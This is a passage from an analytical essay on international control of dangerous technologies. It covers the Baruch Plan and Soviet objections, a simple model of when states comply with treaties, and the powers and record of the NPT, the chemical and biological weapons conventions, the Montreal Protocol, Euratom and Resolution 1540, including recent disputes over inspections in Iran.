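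Even good inspectors would have trouble interpreting what they found, because the plants would be legal. If one national plant in a hundred secretly diverted material, 1,000 plants would include 10 diverters. Inspectors who noticed something suspicious at 90 percent of the diverting plants and 10 percent of the innocent ones would raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Only one alarm in twelve would be genuine, and few governments would risk a war on those odds.

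### Why ownership seemed to solve the problem

The consultants proposed making it illegal for anyone except an international Atomic Development Authority to mine uranium or build plutonium reactors. Inspectors would no longer need to work out why a country was mining uranium, because a mine opened by anyone but the Authority would be a "red light" in itself. So would building a plutonium reactor or interfering with one of the Authority's plants. A secret programme would also have to complete every step from the mine to the bomb, and the consultants thought nobody could hide an effort that large.

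The plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium is useful for bombs only to someone who already has uranium. Geologists believed that rich uranium deposits occurred only under special conditions, so the Authority would have a limited number of places to watch. The consultants acknowledged that control would be vastly harder if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron.

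The consultants wanted the Authority to have a monopoly on mining, refining and enriching uranium, making plutonium and researching atomic explosives. They wanted to leave everything else in national hands. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate power from "denatured" fuel that the Authority had treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that the Authority would generate about half of the world's atomic power and others could generate the rest.

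Denaturing was the weakest part of the scheme. The consultants said that a skilled team could remove the denaturant, and that a country might turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons in two or three years. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says that reactor fuel that nobody could use for weapons is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was. Without such fuel, the Authority would have had to take over most of the power industry or send far more inspectors into it.

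The argument for ownership also has a gap. The red light comes from forbidding national plants, and it would work just as well if a treaty closed every uranium mine and enrichment plant in the world. Any new one would be a warning sign, and no international body would have to own anything. The consultants considered something like this when they discussed whether to "bury the whole idea". They rejected it because they expected great benefits from atomic power and medicine, and thought efforts to suppress inquiry always fail. They also argued that an agency had to run plants and do research to understand what it was looking for. These are good reasons, but they make the case for an owner depend partly on wanting the technology's benefits, not only on safety.

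### What Baruch added

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. In *The Baruch Plan*, a speech to the Commission on 14 June, Baruch (1946) kept most of the consultants' scheme but loosened its rule on ownership. The Authority could have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities, and arrangements for mines would vary with local conditions.

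His main addition was punishment. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance for five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb
- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or held its licence
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence or contrary to its terms.

Bernard Baruch suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals as well as states, on the principles the Allies were then applying at Nuremberg. Under his plan, no state could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. At the time, each of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block penalties against anyone.

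Baruch supported this by arguing that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But once the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He concluded that this would leave too little time for a long discussion of what to do.

The timing argument supports quick detection and penalties agreed in advance more than it supports abolishing the veto. Twelve months is plenty of time for a vote, and Baruch himself presumed that no country would start a war with only one bomb. The better argument against the veto is that a permanent member could break the treaty and then block the Council's response indefinitely.

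Several Americans thought the veto hardly mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe quote Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, who pointed out that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms.

The 12-month figure also shows a drawback of the plan. By putting plants in countries that did not yet have any, the Authority would have given their governments a shorter route to a bomb. The consultants had accepted this. They did not expect the Authority to defend its plants against the host country, and thought a UN guard could be little more than a token. Safety in an emergency would instead have depended on states deterring one another. The consultants planned to spread the plants and stockpiles so evenly that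 if one country seized those on its territory, its rivals could seize those on theirs.

### How much authority the plan involved

| Power | What the American proposals offered |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Strong. Access to licensed sites and to any region for uranium surveys. The consultants suggested that a court might request access to other suspect sites. |
| Decide by majority | Yes for punishment, since no state could veto it. Voting rules for most other decisions were left to negotiation. |
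| Act directly on people or property | Very strong over property. The Authority would own or manage mines, plants and material. Baruch also suggested trials of individuals. |
| Punish | Yes in law, but with no army. States would have to carry out any serious penalty. |
| Bind states that never joined or wish to leave | Unclear. Baruch gave no rule for either case. |

The proposed supranational authority would have had more control over property than the IAEA or the European Union has today. It would still have been far from a world state, because it would have governed only one industry and any large country could have overpowered its guards.

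The uncertainty about the fifth power is serious. The consultants wanted the Authority to control uranium wherever it occurred in useful quantities, but a country with rich deposits might have declined to join. The members would then have had to buy its ore, leave the ore outside the Authority's control or use force. Baruch offered to give up the American bombs "if the world will join in a pact", which left open what would happen if some countries refused.

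Baruch spoke about consent in grand terms. He addressed the delegates as "My Fellow Citizens of the World" and told them that governments belong to their peoples. If he read the signs correctly, he said, those peoples wanted international law "with teeth in it". But the only procedure for consent he named was for the United States, which would take part "subject of course to our constitutional processes". For a treaty, that normally means a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He did not say how other countries' peoples would agree, or how anyone could later remove the people who ran the Authority.

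The consultants went a little further. They wanted the Authority to answer to "the nations and peoples whose instrument it will be", and suggested that the Security Council might supervise it much as congressional committees supervise American agencies. But members of the Security Council are appointed by governments rather than elected like members of Congress, and some of those governments, including Stalin's, did not let their own people remove them.

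The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as scientists learned more, but they did not settle who would make the final decision to move it. A country's people might therefore consent to give up their uranium mines without knowing that ten years later the Authority would take over their reactors as well.

### The Soviet case

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a different plan on 19 June 1946, which the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) summarised in a cable home. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. Gromyko also wanted two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and one to work out how to prevent harmful uses, including methods of control and sanctions.

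In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko defended banning atomic weapons before setting up a full system of control. He argued that governments had already outlawed poison gas and germ warfare, so they could outlaw a weapon that mainly killed civilians in cities. He also said that a control system would take a long time to negotiate, and that meanwhile the United States was still making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. Eelco van Kleffens, the Dutch delegate, had replied to the original proposal by listing earlier weapons bans that had failed, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a newspaper report from the time. His reply is a strong argument against relying on a ban alone, but it does not answer Gromyko's complaint that one side kept arming during the talks.

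The Soviet government also expected to lose the votes, and the veto was its only protection against a majority made up of its rivals. At the meeting where Gromyko presented his plan, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support of Baruch. With the United States, they made up half of the Commission's twelve members. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote that any controlling organisation would in reality probably be American.

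The two sides were closer on voting than their rhetoric suggests. Gromyko told the Security Council that the inspection body could make some decisions by majority vote. He also agreed that violators should be punished, and in July 1946 he had said that the Council could impose sanctions on them, as Papers Past's *Atomic Energy* reports. But he refused to give up the veto over those sanctions. This was still a large difference, since the veto would have let the Soviet Union block any penalty against itself.

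Soviet officials objected to international ownership. Gromyko said that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. Andrei Vyshinsky, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, later argued that an international owner "could very easily paralyse the development of many countries", in a speech summarised in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand. They had a point, because the Authority would have chosen where to build large power plants. The consultants also admitted that an international agency would have difficulty selling so much electricity inside a national economy.

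The order of the stages was probably the hardest problem. The Authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, including Soviet uranium. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only when the whole system of control was working. The consultants assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway through, their country would "at all times be in a favorable position". Wallace compared the negotiations to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing.

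The Americans had a similar worry, because they would have had to share scientific knowledge early. The Soviet Union would have had to disclose a map of its mines and laboratories, which an enemy could use to choose bombing targets. Each government would have had to give up information it could not take back before it knew whether the other would keep its word. The sequence Gromyko proposed had the same fault, since the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had agreed how to inspect Soviet factories.

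### Einstein and the Soviet scientists

In a 1947 open letter to the UN General Assembly, Einstein argued for going further. He wanted the Assembly to have authority over the Security Council and its vetoes, and he wanted voters to elect the delegates directly. If the Soviet Union refused to take part, he thought other countries should form a partial world government that it could join later.

Four leading Soviet scientists, Sergei Vavilov, Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe and Nikolai Semyonov, published a reply to Einstein. They said that a world government would be a front for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies, and that he was asking the Soviet people to give up an independence they had fought for. They also objected to his idea of direct elections, because much of humanity still lived under colonial rule and colonial administrations would in practice pick those countries' delegates.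 Einstein answered that they opposed anarchy in economic life but defended it between states by insisting on unlimited sovereignty.

Scientists in Stalin's Soviet Union could hardly have published anything else, so the letter is poor evidence of what they privately believed. Soviet elections also offered voters no real choice. But the scientists' argument about the colonies does not depend on their sincerity. A world vote in 1947 would have excluded many people or misrepresented their views, so an authority founded on it would have had a weak claim to popular consent.

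Einstein's fallback, a partial world government without the Soviet Union, would also have left the country most likely to build the next bomb outside its control. Stalin would probably have seen it as a hostile alliance, whatever its founders intended.

### Why the plan failed

The Commission approved the essentials of the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, according to a US government chronology held by ICAAD. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, because a plan to control atomic energy everywhere could not leave out the Soviet Union.

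Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Some of the causes were personal. Truman appointed Baruch largely to please Congress and conservatives, and soon regretted it. Baruch changed the consultants' plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for it. He also stressed the veto so much in public that he left himself little room to compromise. Still, Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

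After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. A memory from so long afterwards is weak evidence on its own, but documents from the time support it. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* includes cables in which Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, carefully planned their position. In November 1946 Molotov even suggested proposing an international control body under the Security Council, but the archive concludes that the two men did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

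American support was also weak. The United States was shrinking its army, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe. Others expected to keep the monopoly for years, partly because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government was negotiating for much the same reason.

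The underlying problem was that reassuring the Americans conflicted with Soviet security. Inspections thorough enough to convince the Americans that there was no secret Soviet programme would also have shown them where to strike. More courteous diplomacy could not have removed this conflict, but Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that agreement would have been easier if the two countries had been equal in nuclear and conventional forces, or if they had clashed less over Europe and Asia. They also mention coercion, which Bertrand Russell and others recommended.

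"Overdetermined" is a strong word for a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, the plan could have succeeded only if both governments had wanted it and then found an order of stages that both could survive, and neither condition was close to being met.

### What the failure proves

The consultants wanted to rid the world of national atomic weapons, and by that standard the alternative to their authority failed badly. They had expected the American monopoly to fade within five to twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after they wrote. The number of bombs in the world grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. States later limited the spread of the bomb through the NPT's inspections of national plants, which the consultants thought could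 offer no real security. This counts against their confidence that only international ownership would work. No country has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945, which could mean that the authority was unnecessary. But this may be the result of deterrence or luck, and it is impossible to tell from a single history how much each contributed.

There is better evidence that the authority could not have been established in 1946. One country had the bomb, its main rival was racing to build one, and neither trusted the other. But it does not follow that equal rivals, or governments facing a danger that gave neither side a military advantage, would also refuse such an authority.

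The ten votes in favour show that governments will endorse a powerful authority in principle, even one that could overrule them. They are weaker evidence that governments would accept one in practice. Only the United States had bombs to surrender, and it could keep them until the last stage. The negotiators never finished a treaty, so no government had to ask its parliament or its people to ratify one.

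The authority was never tried, so nobody found out whether it would have worked. The failure of the negotiations did not disprove the consultants' central idea, that a forbidden plant is easier to spot than a permitted plant put to a forbidden use. Their hope that international ownership would end national rivalry is more doubtful. Governments would still have competed over where the Authority built its plants and who ran them, and each would have known that it might one day need to seize the nearest plant.

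## How much authority existing technology controls have over states

The American consultants of 1946 thought that inspecting national plants could not give real security. In the following decades, governments nevertheless controlled most dangerous technologies through treaties that provided for inspectors at most, and several of these treaties have lasted. No world police force enforces them. Each member complies because it expects to do better that way than by cheating or leaving.

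### When a state has reason to comply

Suppose a government would gain G by cheating in secret and would lose L if other states caught and punished it, which happens with probability p. If it cares about nothing else, it complies when

p × L > G

Suppose a hidden weapons plant is worth $10 billion (G) to a government and punishment would cost it $25 billion (L) in lost trade. If inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding the plant, the expected penalty is $12.5 billion and the government complies. At 30 percent, the expected penalty is $7.5 billion and the government cheats. The break-even chance is G/L, or 40 percent. This assumes the government keeps the benefit of the plant after discovery. If it also loses that benefit, the break-even chance falls to G/(G + L), or about 29 percent.

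The condition fails for a decisive weapon. If the plant would let the government dominate its rivals and is worth $100 billion, even certain detection costs it only $25 billion. Better inspections cannot help, because p cannot exceed 1. The penalty would have to be at least four times as large, and a state that has just become dominant may be able to stop anyone from imposing one. An article in War on the Rocks applies similar reasoning to AI, arguing that if a large enough lead gave a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading state would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

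The condition can also fail when the weapon is ready before anyone responds. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of finding the $10 billion plant, but only a 20 percent chance of finding it before the government has a bomb. If they find it in time, the penalty is $25 billion. If they find it too late, which happens 70 percent of the time, frightened neighbours impose only $5 billion of sanctions. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 25 + 0.7 × 5, or $8.5 billion. That is less than $10 billion, so the government cheats despite a 90 percent chance of being caught.

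The strategist Fred Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to gain even if caught. He considered how world opinion and the injured country's government might react, as well as military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without a treaty and measures that go further. The difference between the last two matters because merely restoring that situation removes the cheater's advantage but leaves it hardly worse off than if nobody had signed.

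Inspections can reduce the gain from cheating (G) as well as raise the chance of detection (p). *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) counts both effects, since a programme may be worth less to a government that has to hide it from inspectors. A stronger response to detection also has dangers. *Incentives for Cheating Given Imperfect Detection* models a state that hides extra weapons to gain a first-strike advantage, and whose rival may strike first if it finds out.

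Governments do not really calculate this way, and nobody can put a dollar value on a bomb. For many governments G is probably negative, because a bomb would cost a lot and frighten their neighbours, so they would comply without inspectors. Verification and penalties matter for the few that are tempted, and for neighbours who need to know that a country is not one of them.

### Why states often fail to punish

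The condition assumes a penalty, but some other state has to impose it. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett (1999) treats many shared problems as a prisoners' dilemma. In its basic form, each country does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would gain if everyone cooperated. Within a country, a court could solve the problem by enforcing a contract, but no court can do this between countries. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members have their own reasons to join, comply and punish.

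A simple example, similar to Barrett's models, shows how little this may achieve. Each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 10, which gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 4. If all 100 cut, each is 390 better off, but no country would cut alone. Three countries can form a lasting treaty, because each gets 12 at a cost of 10, and if one left, the other two would stop cutting too. A fourth member makes the treaty unstable. Any of the four could leave and get 12 for nothing, instead of 16 at a cost of 10, because the other three would still find it worthwhile to continue.

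If the benefit were 0.11 instead of 4, the same reasoning would produce a treaty with 91 members, but full cooperation would be worth only 1 to each country. Barrett reports, as a general result he calls depressing, that cooperation is often harder to achieve when there is more to gain from it.

In principle, countries that deal with each other for years can do better through reciprocity, with each cooperating as long as the others do. Barrett objects that this theory leaves out renegotiation. After one country cheats, the injured countries may prefer a new deal to a long punishment that hurts them too, and a cheater can foresee this. With three or more countries, a treaty that survives renegotiation may not sustain full cooperation. Large violations also call for large penalties, which usually do more harm to the countries imposing them, so threats to impose them are harder to believe.

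He distinguishes complying with a treaty from taking part in it. A state that gives notice and leaves is no longer bound by the treaty. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had never joined, so a penalty big enough to keep states in will also deter cheating. This argument fits pollution better than weapons, because a secret bomb programme can be more valuable to a state than an open one. But it explains why strict inspections are much less useful if a state can leave without penalty.

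### The powers of six regimes

Besides the NPT, five arrangements show how much authority states have accepted. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned making and keeping biological weapons since 1975. The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Euratom, founded by six European countries in 1957, promotes and polices civilian nuclear energy in its member states. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from private groups.

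| Regime | Inspect | Decide by majority | Act directly on people or property | Punish | Bind outsiders and leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and IAEA | Yes | Yes, on the IAEA's board | No | Weak: cut off aid, report to the Security Council | No. Three months' notice to leave |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, in principle anywhere in a member state | Yes, by two-thirds | No. Members must prosecute | Weak: suspend rights, refer to the UN | No, but limits outsiders' trade. 90 days' notice |
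| Biological Weapons Convention | No | No | No | No. Members can complain to the Security Council | No. Three months' notice |
| Montreal Protocol | No. Members report their own figures | Yes, to tighten limits on listed chemicals | No | Some: suspend a member's privileges, including trade | No, but bans trade with outsiders. One year's notice |
| Euratom | Yes, at any time | Yes, on many matters | Yes. Owns material and gives orders to firms | Yes, against firms | No. Members can leave |
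| Resolution 1540 | No | Yes, but five states have a veto | No. States must legislate | None in the resolution | Yes, all UN members |

None of the six combines inspection with power over outsiders. The Security Council did combine them in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when it ordered the defeated country to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to see that it did. After the 2003 invasion, American search teams found no remaining stockpiles, so the disarmament had largely worked. But the inspectors had never convinced the United States of this, and the sanctions backing the inspections greatly harmed ordinary Iraqis.

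### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of these regimes. Every UN member has joined, and members have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes much of the treaty's success to the way it changed incentives. It bans trade between members and non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products containing them. As more countries joined, staying out meant losing more customers and suppliers. The threat was believable because production could have moved to countries outside the treaty without the ban, which gave members their own reason to enforce it. By 2008 they had never had to impose it. Rich countries also paid poorer ones for the cost of complying, contributing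 $2.27 billion by July 2007.

When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol in the 1990s, the other members hinted that they would restrict its trade. Barrett reports that this worked, although the treaty did not specify its penalties for non-compliance. He also thinks the payments to poor countries made the trade threat fairer, since some of those countries cared much less about the ozone layer than rich countries did.

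The protocol also contains a narrow supranational power. If members can't agree on a faster phase-out of a listed chemical, they can adopt one by a two-thirds vote, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it. But adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In practice, members have tightened the limits by consensus. The voting rule may have made compromise easier, because a lone objector knows the rest could outvote it.

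The treaty has no inspectors, but serious cheating has still been detected. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell within a couple of years. Stations abroad could detect the gas because it drifts across borders, and the Chinese government had little to gain by protecting a few foam factories.

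Barrett contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could ask for a generous limit and cancel out the penalty. The United States stayed out, and Canada's emissions in 2005 were 30 percent above its target.

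Besides its design, the ozone treaty benefited from starting conditions that Barrett calls "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The companies that made them were also in the best position to sell the substitutes. If Barrett is right that the trade ban mattered as well, states can put strong pressure on countries outside a treaty without having authority over them. The same pressure might not work where the forbidden product is worth more to a country than the trade it would lose.

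### Nuclear weapons

Under the NPT, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China may have nuclear weapons while they negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire them and accepts IAEA inspections. Article X lets any member leave on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

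In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. These are large achievements compared with what people expected, though it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, the political scientist Daniel Verdier describes proliferation as many prisoner's dilemmas between pairs of local rivals, which the superpowers can manage with threats and bribes. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to give up work that could have led to a bomb. To the extent that he is right, the nuclear regime has relied on the power of a few dominant states as well as on agreement.

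Before 1991, IAEA inspections had a serious gap because they mostly covered material that governments declared. Iraq ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which requires more information and gives inspectors access to more places. Most countries have accepted it, but each has to agree to it separately.

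North Korea exploited the NPT's withdrawal clause. It joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In March 1993, after the IAEA asked to visit two suspect sites, North Korea gave notice that it would leave. It suspended the notice one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for oil and reactors. The deal collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, claiming that it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) lists the NPT, the inspection agreement with the IAEA and the 1994 deal among the commitments North Korea broke.

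Inspectors noticed the discrepancy fourteen years before the test, so detection was not the main problem. The Security Council already had the legal power to impose sanctions but imposed none until 2006. China did not want its neighbour to collapse, and South Korea's capital was within range of North Korean artillery. In the compliance condition, the probability of detection p was high, but North Korea's government badly wanted a bomb and had good reason to doubt that anyone would impose a large enough penalty L. A treaty that forbade withdrawal would have made North Korea's conduct more clearly illegal but would not have reduced the harm that war or sanctions could do to its neighbours.

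Iran is still a member, and other states did use force against it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since, and has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium.

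The IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That is a short technical step from weapons grade, which is about 90 percent. The agency's director general has said the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. They also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about just before the attacks and that they had planned to visit on the day the bombing started.

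Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. The threat was credible, since the United States and Israel had struck the country again that February and killed its supreme leader. An interim deal to end the war led to another dispute in June. According to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026), the head of the IAEA signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, and Iran said this would happen only after a final deal. In the quarter before the board met in November, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, according to Murphy.

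Iran may also leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). By 23 November several drafts were awaiting a decision by the country's leaders (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026). Iran's security chief has ruled out sending the enriched uranium abroad (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

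The strikes on Iran raised the penalty for violating (L), both for Iran and for any state tempted to follow it, and set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium. They also ended the inspections that had kept track of its stockpile, which lowered the chance of detecting a violation (p). They probably increased what Iran would gain from a bomb (G), because a country that has been attacked twice has more reason to want a deterrent. It is still unclear whether the attacks made an Iranian bomb less likely. The episode shows that states can punish a suspected violator without any supranational authority, but that doing so can seriously damage verification.

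### Chemical and biological weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in July 2023.

On paper, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have broad powers. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. The inspected state can protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment and papers, and can keep the team outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after it arrives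 in the country.

No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A member that requests one may have to reveal its intelligence, may look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. The possibility of an inspection may deter some cheating, but a power that members are reluctant to use probably adds less to p than the treaty text suggests.

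Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb it. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In 2017, however, aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the investigation. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, over the objections of Russia and others, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. Members could use majority votes to get around Russia's veto and identify attackers, but not to impose a penalty that a government fighting for survival would fear.

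Inspectors also find it much harder to detect a few grams of poison in a laboratory than to count shells by the tonne. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of chemical weapons. Six months later someone used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury to try to kill a former Russian spy, and Britain blamed the Russian state.

This problem is far worse for biology, because a few cells can grow into a large batch and the same fermenters can make vaccines or weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, only a small support office. The Soviet Union began to expand a secret weapons programme almost as soon as it had signed the convention, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated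 meat. American officials suspected the truth, but they had no right to inspect the site, and a complaint to the Security Council would have met a Soviet veto. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992.

Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would put commercial and biodefence secrets at risk. Both objections have some force, since inspectors would have to tell legal research from illegal research in the same building. But the Soviet weapons programme was enormous, and even clumsy inspectors with the right to visit suspicious sites would have made it harder to hide. A treaty without inspections can still express a shared rule and give honest governments a reason to stop, but this one gave the Soviet government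 almost nothing to fear.

### Ownership in Europe and laws for every state

Article 86 of the Euratom treaty makes special fissile materials, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community, which is what the consultants of 1946 wanted for the whole world. Euratom's inspectors can go anywhere at any time to check on the material under their control, and if someone refuses them access, the European Commission can seek a court order. The Commission can also warn a company, take away its material or put it under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put a German fuel manufacturer under outside management for failing to keep proper track of its enriched uranium.

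Euratom's ownership of fissile material gives it less control than ownership usually would. Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty gives whoever properly holds the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, so a power company runs its reactor much as it would if it owned the fuel. The international authority proposed in 1946 would have operated the dangerous plants itself. Euratom's ownership and inspections also exclude material for defence, and France, a founding member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960.

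No one has shown that a Euratom member secretly turned safeguarded civilian material into a bomb, but most members were allies under American protection and had little reason to try. Euratom shows that states will accept direct supranational power over a dangerous industry when they expect to benefit, trust the other members and can exempt their military programs. Britain left in 2020, and the Community gave up its title to the nuclear material there.

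Resolution 1540 has a much wider reach but requires less of states. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution orders every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to guard the related materials, and to control their export. Because the Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that allows binding orders, these duties also apply to states that never joined the weapons treaties.

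More than 180 governments have reported to the committee that oversees the resolution, and many have passed new laws. The committee has a small group of experts but no inspectors, and the resolution sets no penalty for a state that does nothing. A government can pass a law against selling pathogens without training customs officers to recognise them. The resolution was easy for most governments to accept because it restricted smugglers and terrorists and explicitly preserved states' own rights under the weapons treaties. It is good evidence that the Council can legally bind states outside it, but gives little reason to think the Council could make a determined government disarm.

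### Schell's change of mind

None of these regimes abolished nuclear weapons, and the American writer Jonathan Schell at first thought that only a transformation of world politics could. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), he described how a nuclear war might end human life. He argued that states keep nuclear weapons because they reserve the right to settle disputes by force, so getting rid of the weapons for good would also require people to give up war and settle disputes another way. He called this reinventing politics and left the details to others. Many readers thought he was calling for a world government.

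Two years later, in *The Abolition*, Schell argued that states could get rid of nuclear weapons without settling that larger question. People can't forget how to build a bomb, which he had seen as an obstacle to abolition but now saw as a safeguard. If a state broke an agreement and rearmed, the others could rearm too, so cheating would bring it no lasting advantage. The ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would replace the weapons themselves as a deterrent. States would keep their independence and existing borders, and would agree on inspections, limits to conventional forces and how ready each could be to rebuild.

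Schell was trying to lower G in the compliance condition. Suppose two countries can each build a first bomb in eight weeks and one more every week after that. One starts secretly, and the other notices after two weeks and starts too. The cheater then has a monopoly for two weeks, with about two bombs to use. If its rival has many well-protected factories, two bombs can't stop it from rearming, and the cheater has gained little. If the rival has one factory, or takes six months to notice, the monopoly could be decisive.

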